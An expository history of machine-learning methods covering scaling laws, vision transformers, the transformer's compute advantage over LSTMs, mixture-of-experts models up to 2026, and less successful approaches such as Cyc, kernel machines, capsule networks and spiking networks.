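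Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, published the argument for larger models in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Their curve for the loss as a function of training compute is

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is measured in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. With the 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations that Epoch AI lists for the 2017 transformer, the formula gives a loss of 3.0. With GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³, it gives 1.8. The typical probability of the right token rises from one in 20 to one in six. The curve therefore predicted a steady gain from a 42,000-fold increase in compute, but it could not tell anyone which new tasks a model with the lower loss would be able to do.

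"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also found that the exact shape of a transformer hardly matters. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM made a larger difference. On the same 1,024-token passages, LSTMs predicted the first tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This suggests that the transformer's advantage came from its use of distant words as well as from faster training, though the comparison covered only the older LSTM design.

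### Vision transformers

Images offer a cleaner test of scale because the transformer's rival there, the convolutional network, already ran well on GPUs. Applying attention to every pixel is impractical, since a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels and therefore 2.5 billion pairs to compare. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and treated the 196 squares as words, which leaves about 38,000 pairs. They changed the transformer itself as little as they could.

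Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone, this vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The larger version even did worse than the smaller one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that a convolutional network has some facts about images built in, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it is. A transformer has to learn these from examples. With more pictures, the order reversed:

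| Model | Pictures in first stage of training | Correct on ImageNet | Training, chip-core days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, large | 14 million | 85.3% | 230 |
| Vision transformer, large | 303 million | 87.8% | 680 |
| Vision transformer, huge | 303 million | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| BiT-L, convolutional | 303 million | 87.5% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student, convolutional | ImageNet, plus 303 million without labels | 88.5% | 12,300 |

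The cores belong to TPUs, Google's AI chips. The transformer was only slightly more accurate, but it took much less computing to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning that enough examples make built-in knowledge unnecessary. A researcher with only ImageNet would have seen convolution do better and sensibly kept using it. Hardly anyone outside Google could have checked the result, because the 303 million pictures belonged to the company.

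But the table compares whole training recipes, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge, and later work has weakened their conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that modernised convolutional networks did as well as or better than transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave a convolutional design from 2021 the kind of budget that transformers had been getting. They left the design unchanged and trained it on about 4 billion labelled pictures:

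| Model | Correct on ImageNet | Training, thousands of chip-core hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+, convolutional | 90.4% | 110 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-g | 90.2% | 120 |
| Vision transformer, SoViT-400m | 90.3% | 130 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-G | 90.45% | 280 |

The best network in this convolutional family had reached 86.8% without the extra images. Smith and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons had used weak baselines, typically a convolutional design from 2015, and that there was no strong evidence that transformers were better on images.

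The comparison has gaps. The transformer scores come from other papers, which used 3 billion pictures, and the convolutional networks were tuned for a particular chip and ran less well on an older one. The test also covers only one task, naming the object in a photograph, and leaves out the practical advantage that one transformer architecture can handle both text and images.

In vision, greater scale let the transformer catch up with convolutional networks but did not clearly make it better. That makes sense if much of its success in language came from not having to process a sequence one step at a time, as the LSTM does, because convolutional networks already avoided that limitation.

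### The gain over LSTM at different scales

Researchers often compare methods by how much compute they save. If a new method reaches the same error as an old one with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of more than 200 published results, estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which adds up to a gain of about 22,000.

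Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. First they changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function, position encoding or training rule. Most changes produced gains of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying all the individual gains together, including the one from replacing the LSTM.

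They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. Each fitted curve includes a constant of 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is now measured in single operations. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its gain over the LSTM depends on the loss at which they are compared. At a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the constant, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

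A 2017-style transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the 0.093 of a modern one, so later refinements hardly changed how fast the loss falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise estimates that other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 gave a total gain of perhaps tenfold.

For 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and data, as Chinchilla did, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the older estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger.

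If the curves are extended to smaller amounts of computation, they cross at roughly 10¹³ operations, about what an early-1990s workstation could do in a day. Anyone who had invented the transformer then might have seen no advantage over a recurrent network in a day-long experiment. This is only a rough guess, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations.

Extending the fitted curves upwards is also risky, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. Training that LSTM on 40 tokens per weight took about 10¹⁷ operations, so even the figure of 29 probably relies partly on the fitted curve. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain for 2023 could be anything from 485 to about 36,000, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

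The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. They had only one layer, whereas Graves and colleagues had found that three worked better for speech. Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse than one at both the smallest and the largest size they tested, but that may not hold for much larger models. Training sent error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published guidance on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. On the other hand, the passages were only 128 tokens long, which should have favoured the LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues saw LSTMs fall behind on later tokens. The study leaves out newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, so it measures the transformer's advantage over the LSTM of the 2010s and not over recurrence in general.

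A gain that grows with compute also makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its method appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers without much compute may miss methods of this kind. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that they eventually become hard to miss as compute grows. The essay argues that if nobody had found the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the events of 2017. By then the advantage was large enough to appear in a 12-hour training run, and other researchers started copying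 the design before the conference met.

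## Mixture of experts, 1991 to 2026

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every layer's weights, so a model with twice as many weights takes about twice as much computation to run. A mixture of experts avoids this proportional increase by replacing some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network, or router, that sends each token to only a few of them. The basic design dates from 1991. By 2026 it was close to standard in the largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

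### Weights stored and weights used

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave the formula that most later models adapt:

y = G₁(x) E₁(x) + G₂(x) E₂(x) + … + G_n(x) E_n(x)

G(x) = softmax(the k highest entries of x W_g)

Here x is the list of numbers representing a token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and W_g holds the gate's parameters. The gate scores every expert, and the softmax, as in attention, turns the k highest scores into weights. The other experts get a weight of exactly zero, so the program doesn't have to run them.

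A layer might have 8 experts, of which 2 are active. In one of Shazeer and colleagues' designs, an expert has 512 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 512 outputs, so it contains 512 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 512 = 1,048,576 weights. If the gate's scores are 1, 3, 0, −1, 2, 0, 1 and −2, the layer uses experts 2 and 5, which have the highest scores, and multiplies their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. If the first number in expert 2's output is 10 and the first in expert 5's is 4, the first number in the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, or about 8.4.

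| | Weights stored | Weights used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (512 × 8) | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Experts | 8,388,608 | 2,097,152 |
| Total | 8,392,704 | 2,101,248 |

With 80 experts instead of 8, the layer would store ten times as many weights, but computation would rise by less than 2%, with all of the increase in the gate.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, also uses 2 of 8 experts in each layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as having 47 billion weights, of which each token uses 13 billion. That is more than a quarter of the weights because every token also uses the attention layers. Using fewer weights per token reduces computation, but all 47 billion must stay in memory because the next token may need any expert.

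### Competing experts in 1991

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* to stop subtasks from interfering with each other. When one network learns several subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can undo progress on another. Separate experts avoid this if the gate learns which expert should handle which examples. The inventors were not trying to save computation, and every expert still ran on every training example.

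Earlier systems compared the right answer with a blend of the experts' outputs. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal weights give 6 and 9. The blend is 7.5, so training pushes both outputs up, and each expert learns to make up for the other's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues instead measured each expert's squared error separately and averaged the results, which gives 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5. The second expert's error of 1 is below this average, so the gate learns to give it more weight on similar examples, and the experts specialise. The version they used in their experiments also made the best expert on each example learn fastest.

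"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" (1991) tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with two frequency measurements for each recording. A mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the training data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of roughly the same size. Both classified 90% of the test vowels correctly. In every run, the gate ended up using only two or three experts. This did no harm on such a small task, but in a large model it would waste most of the weights.

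Researchers kept studying the method over the next two decades, but it did not become standard. Shazeer and colleagues list versions whose experts were support vector machines or other statistical models, and in most of them the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever used mixtures as layers inside a deep network and raised the possibility of running only some of the experts.

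Researchers had little reason to add so many weights earlier, because extra weights are useful only when there is enough data to train them. Experiments in the early 2010s that switched off parts of a network used at most 600,000 images. Shazeer and colleagues doubted that the labels of so few images could train millions of weights, let alone billions.

### Making experts suit graphics chips

GPUs were a poor match for this kind of model because they are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, or choosing between different calculations. Shazeer and colleagues dealt with this by switching whole experts on or off. Once the program has gathered the tokens for an expert, the GPU can process them in one large, dense multiplication, which it does well.

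But dividing up the tokens leaves each expert with a small batch, and as with the LSTM, a GPU needs large batches to run efficiently. If a GPU processes 1,024 tokens and each goes to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives 16 on average. The solution was to give every GPU its own copy of the ordinary layers but keep a single copy of each expert, which received tokens from all the GPUs. With 32 GPUs, each expert's average batch grows from 16 tokens to 512.

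The tokens then had to travel between chips, and a GPU could do thousands of operations in the time it took to send one number. An expert like the one above does roughly 1,000 multiplications for each number that goes in or out. Doubling the size of its hidden layer doubles that ratio, so Shazeer and colleagues made their experts' hidden layers large.

The unused experts of 1991 returned as a serious problem. A favoured expert gets more training, which makes it better, so the gate favours it even more. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, based on the total gate weight T that each expert receives in a batch:

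penalty = constant × (standard deviation of T / mean of T)²

A second penalty evened out the number of tokens per expert. That number changes in whole steps, so, like a threshold unit's output, it has no useful slope. The penalty therefore used the probability that each expert would be chosen after random noise was added to the gate's scores. Without either penalty, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. With both, it had 1.14 times the average, and the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

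They placed these layers between LSTM layers and tested them on a standard collection of about a billion words. After ten passes through the data, the large mixture that needed the least computation had a perplexity of 34.1, against 34.7 for the best published LSTM, and used 6% as many operations per word. GPU time fell by less, from 1,888 hours to 240, partly because the GPUs ran less efficiently on the mixture.

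Adding weights to the experts kept improving the model only when there was more training text. With a billion words, the gains tailed off beyond a billion weights. With 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion weights, where it was 39% lower than for an LSTM with the same computation per word, but it rose again at 137 billion.

### The Switch Transformer

Google put experts into a transformer in 2020. The system, GShard, had over 600 billion weights and was trained on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026). Few others adopted the method. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) attributed this to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training, and noted that chips and software libraries were still geared to dense multiplication.

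"Switch Transformers" (2021) simplified the method, mainly by sending each token to only one expert. Shazeer had assumed in 2017 that a gate needed at least two experts to compare, but one worked and reduced the amount of data sent between chips.

TPUs also need to know the size of every calculation in advance, whereas nobody knows how many tokens an expert will get until the gate has chosen. Fedus and colleagues gave every expert a fixed number of places:

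places = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has 160 places. Any further tokens skip the layer and go on unchanged, while empty places waste computation. Typically less than 1% of tokens missed out, thanks to a simpler balancing penalty:

penalty = 0.01 × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens sent to an expert, and P is the average probability the gate assigns to that expert. With four experts in perfect balance, the penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.01. If the gate sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 0.04.

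Training with 16-bit numbers failed at first. Using 32 bits for the calculations inside the gate and 16 bits elsewhere made training stable with almost no loss of speed.

Fedus and colleagues reported that their mixture-of-experts models trained up to seven times as fast as a dense model with the same computation per token. The advantage over T5-Large, a larger dense model, was smaller. On the same 32 TPU cores, their best version reached a chosen quality in 63 hours and T5-Large in 131. Their largest models, with up to a trillion weights, trained four times as fast as T5-XXL, Google's largest model in that dense family. Even so, many leading models remained dense for several years. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used all 405 billion of its weights for every token.

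### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 58 layers with 256 experts each. In each of these layers, a token uses 8 of the 256, plus one shared expert that every token uses. An expert has about 44 million weights, so the experts together hold about 656 billion, or 98% of the model.

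Many small experts allow far more combinations than a few large ones. There are 28 ways to choose 2 experts from 8, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 8 from 256. The shared expert can learn what is useful for every token, so the others don't each have to learn it.

A strong balancing penalty makes a model worse because it pulls the weights away from values that predict text well. DeepSeek relied mainly on a bias, a number for each expert that the program adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount. An overloaded expert with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.03 loses to one with a score of 0.58 and no bias. The bias doesn't affect how much weight a chosen expert's output gets.

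In a smaller test, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) found that this method cut the busiest expert's load from 94% above average to 3% above, with slightly better perplexity than with a penalty. In DeepSeek-V3, the load was balanced enough across experts that no token had to skip a layer.

Moving data between GPUs was harder. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs in groups of eight, with links of 160 gigabytes a second within a group and 50 between groups. Without special measures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four groups and sent it over the slower links between groups only once per group. They also wrote a schedule that transferred some tokens while the GPUs worked on others, and custom code that set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processors for communication. Together,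 these measures hid nearly all the delay.

The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and test runs. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, counting six per active weight for each token. Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as many.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat that model on most benchmarks before either had further training. V3 solved 61.6% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 49.0% for the other model, but was slightly worse at predicting a standard collection of text. The two models also differed in their training data and other parts of their design, so the saving can't be attributed to the experts alone.

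DeepSeek asked chip makers for hardware that would take over communication, but its next major design had less need for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that calculation now takes longer than communication within each expert layer. A single program handles the experts in waves, computing one wave while it sends tokens to the next, and runs the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional code.

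Links between chips have also improved. *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture*, from Nvidia, which sells such links, stresses that these models depend heavily on them and advertises 1.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek, however, calculates that extra bandwidth brings little benefit beyond a certain point. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte a second of bandwidth is enough to support about 6 trillion operations a second. As in 2017, this ratio of computation to bandwidth is proportional to the size of an expert's hidden layer.

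Mixture of experts was thus at first poorly suited to chips designed for dense calculation, and engineers spent years changing the method and its software until it ran well on them. Leading open models adopted it over 30 years after the 1991 paper, but only about eight years after 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues showed how to leave most of a large model idle and still train it efficiently.

### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

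Large open-weight models developed in China, the United States and South Korea now usually use a mixture of experts. The table combines DeepSeek's figures with those in Li, *Kimi K3* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* and NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. The expert counts exclude shared experts.

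| Model | Developer | Total weights (billions) | Active weights (billions) | Active share | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | Arcee AI | 400 | 13 | 3.3% | 4 of 256 |
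| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | South Korean state-backed project | 688 | 33 | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
| Muse Spark (2026) | Meta | 816 | 42 | 5.1% | not given |

Small models are more often dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B is one example. *Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes it as a lightweight option where memory or the budget for running a model is tight.

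Balancing still causes trouble at this scale. In Arcee's early runs, some experts fell out of use and the model stopped improving. The Decoder reports that the cause was a fixed-size correction, like DeepSeek-V3's, that kept overshooting. Arcee made the correction proportional to the imbalance and smoothed it over time, but it introduced five other fixes at the same time, so the effect of each is unclear. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights helped, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why.

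Mixtures also need plenty of fresh data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more than dense models with the same number of active weights when training repeats the same text. There was a hint of this in 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues' mixture did worse than an ordinary LSTM at translating English into Korean. They blamed heavy repetition of a small number of examples.

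Less is public about closed models. IBM's *Was ist eine Mixture of Experts (Mischung von Experten)?* says only that some reports describe OpenAI's GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 and presented them in *Introducing gpt-oss*. According to Li, the larger one picks 4 of 128 experts. OpenAI therefore has experience with the method, but this doesn't show whether its closed models use it.

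Mixture of experts suits companies that serve many users from large clusters. DeepSeek generated V3's answers on units of at least 320 GPUs, with one expert per layer on each GPU, and only heavy traffic can keep that many busy. Moonshot's launch announcement, Kimi (2026), likewise recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips.

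## Methods that scale did not make dominant

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM are famous because they eventually succeeded. Their histories don't show how often neglected methods succeed, because that also depends on how many failed. Suppose seven neglected methods later became dominant. The success rate would be 70% if researchers had neglected ten methods in total, but 1% if they had neglected 700.

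A few stubborn researchers kept neural networks going through the 1990s, but this doesn't show that stubbornness helps unless the supporters of failed methods gave up sooner, and some of them did not. Doug Lenat, for example, worked on Cyc, a database of common sense, for almost 40 years.

It is also hard to tell a bad idea from a good one that was unlucky. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that unsuitable machines can make a good idea look like a failure, but she acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. The best available evidence is what resources each method received and how it then performed.

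### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. The expert systems of the time, programs built from specialists' rules, did well in a narrow field and made absurd mistakes outside it. Lenat thought that they lacked common sense, and that a program with enough of it would learn everything else more easily. His staff therefore typed in common-sense knowledge, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995).

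Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, show how much knowledge is needed to understand a short text. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only if Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To infer this, a program must be given the facts that people react only to events they are aware of and that news of famous people spreads. The team also entered a list of human goals, including curiosity and the wish to seem important, to explain why people pass news on. "Grebes have small wings" had six possible meanings, each of which needed its own kind of entry. For example, the wings might be small compared with a metre stick, with other water birds' wings or with the rest of the grebe.

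The plan relied on the work getting easier as Cyc grew. In 1985 each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles. Cyc would also suggest entries by analogy. If it contained a link between medicine and warfare and a rule about infiltrating an enemy, it could propose a medical version of the rule. They estimated that typing in a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years, and they hoped to nearly finish within a decade.

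They also said in advance that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and they might have to wait until it was nearly full size. This was not absurd, since some methods do work only above a certain size, but it meant that almost any disappointing result could be a reason to continue.

By the early 1990s Lenat expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading in about 1995, but it did not. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that after 40 years the project had produced 30 million rules and taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, 13 times the labour estimated for the encyclopedia. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary, gives similar figures. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent, though its abilities are hard to judge because Lenat's company, Cycorp, was secretive. Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's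 *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies from questions that doctors typed in English.

Unsuitable hardware does not explain why rule-based AI failed to become dominant. Hooker points out that it was well suited to LISP and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured until the 1990s, and that engineers designed several special-purpose computers around these languages. Cyc was limited by the labour needed to write its rules. Even if each rule were worth a thousand words of ordinary text, 30 million rules would be worth 30 billion words, less than a tenth of GPT-3's training data.

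In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that machines still need to represent common sense and reason about it, although he doesn't expect Cyc itself to replace language models. He defends Lenat's goal more than Lenat's method. Language models have since become much better at everyday reasoning without anyone writing the rules by hand.

### Kernel machines on large datasets

Kernel machines, such as the support vector machine, were a leading method around 2000, so nobody can say that researchers ignored them. Their difficulty is that they compare training examples in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples:

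| Training examples | Comparisons | Memory, at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (MNIST) | 3.6 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| 1.2 million (ImageNet contest) | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 terabytes |
| 303 million (Google's private collection) | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ | 370 petabytes |

Finding the weights exactly can take time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. ImageNet has 20 times as many training images as MNIST, so at that rate the calculation would take 8,000 times as long, while one pass through the images with the same network would take 20 times as long. Practical programs avoid storing the whole table, but their training time still tends to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

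In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht found a way around the table. Their program passes each example through D units with fixed random weights w and offsets b, then trains a single layer of weights on the outputs. For common kernels, the outputs for two examples x and y give an estimate of their similarity:

K(x, y) ≈ (2/D) × [cos(w₁·x + b₁) cos(w₁·y + b₁) + … + cos(w_D·x + b_D) cos(w_D·y + b_D)]

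The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of examples, but halving the estimate's error takes four times as many random units. Rosenblatt's perceptron had the same arrangement.

In 2014, a group at IBM matched deep networks on TIMIT, a small speech dataset, using kernel machines with random features. ImageNet provided a larger test. The support vector machines that won its first two contests used a linear kernel, which doesn't require a table comparing every pair of training examples, so they could learn from all the training images. AlexNet then easily beat systems of this type on the same task. The comparison was fair, although it tested the hand-designed features as much as the kernel machines.

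Later researchers derived better kernels from neural networks, because a network with extremely wide layers can behave like a kernel machine during training. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues at Google spread the calculation over many GPUs and handled up to five million examples. They reached 91.2% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a record for a pure kernel method. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached about 96% by 2016, with less than half as many errors.

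Kernel methods may not have become dominant because the researcher fixes the kernel in advance. More data can then improve the weights but not the way the machine compares two pictures, while a deep network learns both. Unsuitable hardware is a less likely explanation, since most of the calculations are large matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle well.

### Capsule networks

The transformer appeared in June 2017 and the first full capsule network in October. It wasn't obvious then which would matter more. Air Street Press' *Who remembers capsule networks* describes an early online discussion of the transformer in which somebody asked what it could do for capsule networks.

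Hinton had worked on capsules for years because he saw a weakness in convolutional networks. They recognise an object wherever it is in a picture, but they need many more examples to recognise it from a new angle. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt.

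Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, connected capsules by "routing by agreement". Suppose one capsule has detected a triangle and another a rectangle, and the layer above has one capsule for a house and one for a boat. With invented numbers, routing works like this:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its output by learned weights to predict the output of each higher one. Both predict (2, 0) for the house. For the boat, the triangle predicts (0, 2) and the rectangle (0, −2).
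2. Each lower capsule starts by giving half its support to the house and half to the boat. The weighted predictions add up to (2, 0) for the house and (0, 0) for the boat.
3. The program shrinks a total of length s to a length of s² / (1 + s²). The house's output becomes (0.8, 0), and the boat's remains zero.
4. The program multiplies each prediction by the higher capsule's output, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This measure of agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the house and 0 for the boat. The program adds it to a running score, and a softmax turns the scores into new shares.
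5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually for three rounds in all.

| Round | Share sent to the house | Length of house output | Length of boat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

The triangle and the rectangle agree about where a house would be, so the network concludes that they form one.

The early results were promising. Sabour and colleagues' capsule network had an error of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error was 5.2% for a capsule network and 8.1% for a convolutional one. On digits distorted in ways absent from training, a capsule network got 79% right and a convolutional one 66%. But routing contributed little on single digits, since the error was still only 0.29% with one round of it. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks together had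 an error of 10.6%, about the same as early convolutional networks. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to model everything in a picture. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech around 2000, which were a good idea but still needed many small insights.

Capsules also ran badly on GPUs and TPUs, although ordinary processors handled them reasonably well. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argue that hardware and software have become so specialised that they hold back unusual ideas. Speed on GPUs and TPUs depends on a small set of hand-tuned routines, and capsules needed operations outside that set. Tools that write new routines automatically often produced slow ones. Barham and Isard found that the best option was to assemble capsules from existing routines, which meant copying and rearranging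 about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

Some of this was fixable. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* reports that custom GPU code (2021) made one of the main operations four times as fast. Slow software must also have discouraged people from trying new versions. But it can't explain the results of Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, who kept the rest of each network the same and replaced routing with fixed, equal connections. They did this for five routing methods. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with Sabour and colleagues' original method in the first row:

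| Routing method | Equal connections | 3 rounds of routing | 10 rounds of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 90.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| EMCaps | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

The one small gain, for GroupCaps, is well within the variation between runs. Routing also failed to help with rotated digits, the kind of problem it was meant to solve. A faster chip would have reduced the running time, but the answers would still have been worse. The experiment's main limitation is that each network had only one capsule layer, on top of an ordinary convolutional network.

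Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested 121 capsule network designs, including deeper ones, in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023). In one network with five capsule layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer had died, meaning their outputs stayed close to zero for every picture. The gradient for a capsule's weights is proportional to its output, and the gradient for its output is proportional to its weights, so neither can recover once both are close to zero. Most of the surviving connections also barely changed between pictures, so the network was not really identifying which parts belonged together.

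Routing between capsules takes a lot of computation on any chip, because every pair of capsules has its own matrix of weights. By Mitterreiter and colleagues' formulas, a layer with n capsules of d numbers each takes about n²d² operations, compared with n²d + nd² for attention. With 100 capsules of 16 numbers, that is 2.6 million operations against 186,000. The best capsule network they could find had classified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, about the same as a single AlexNet in 2012, while leading networks had reached 90%.

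The original routing method therefore failed mainly because of its design. The broader idea did better when *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt routing as a form of attention and matched a standard convolutional network on small images with a quarter of the weights. Nobody seems to have trained such a version with anything near the computing budget of a large vision transformer. There was also less need for it by then because, as Air Street Press notes, larger datasets and altered copies of training images had fixed many of the weaknesses that capsules were meant to address.

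### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses, as nerve cells do. A typical unit adds its input to a stored charge that slowly leaks away:

charge = 0.9 × old charge + input

When the charge reaches 1, the unit sends a pulse and resets to zero. With an input of 0.4 at every step, the charge goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the unit fires at the third step. When a unit doesn't fire, the units after it have no pulse from it to process, which could save a lot of energy.

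A pulse is all-or-nothing, so these units have the same useless slope as Rosenblatt's threshold units. Researchers usually get around this by treating the step as a smooth curve during the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough to train networks with several layers.

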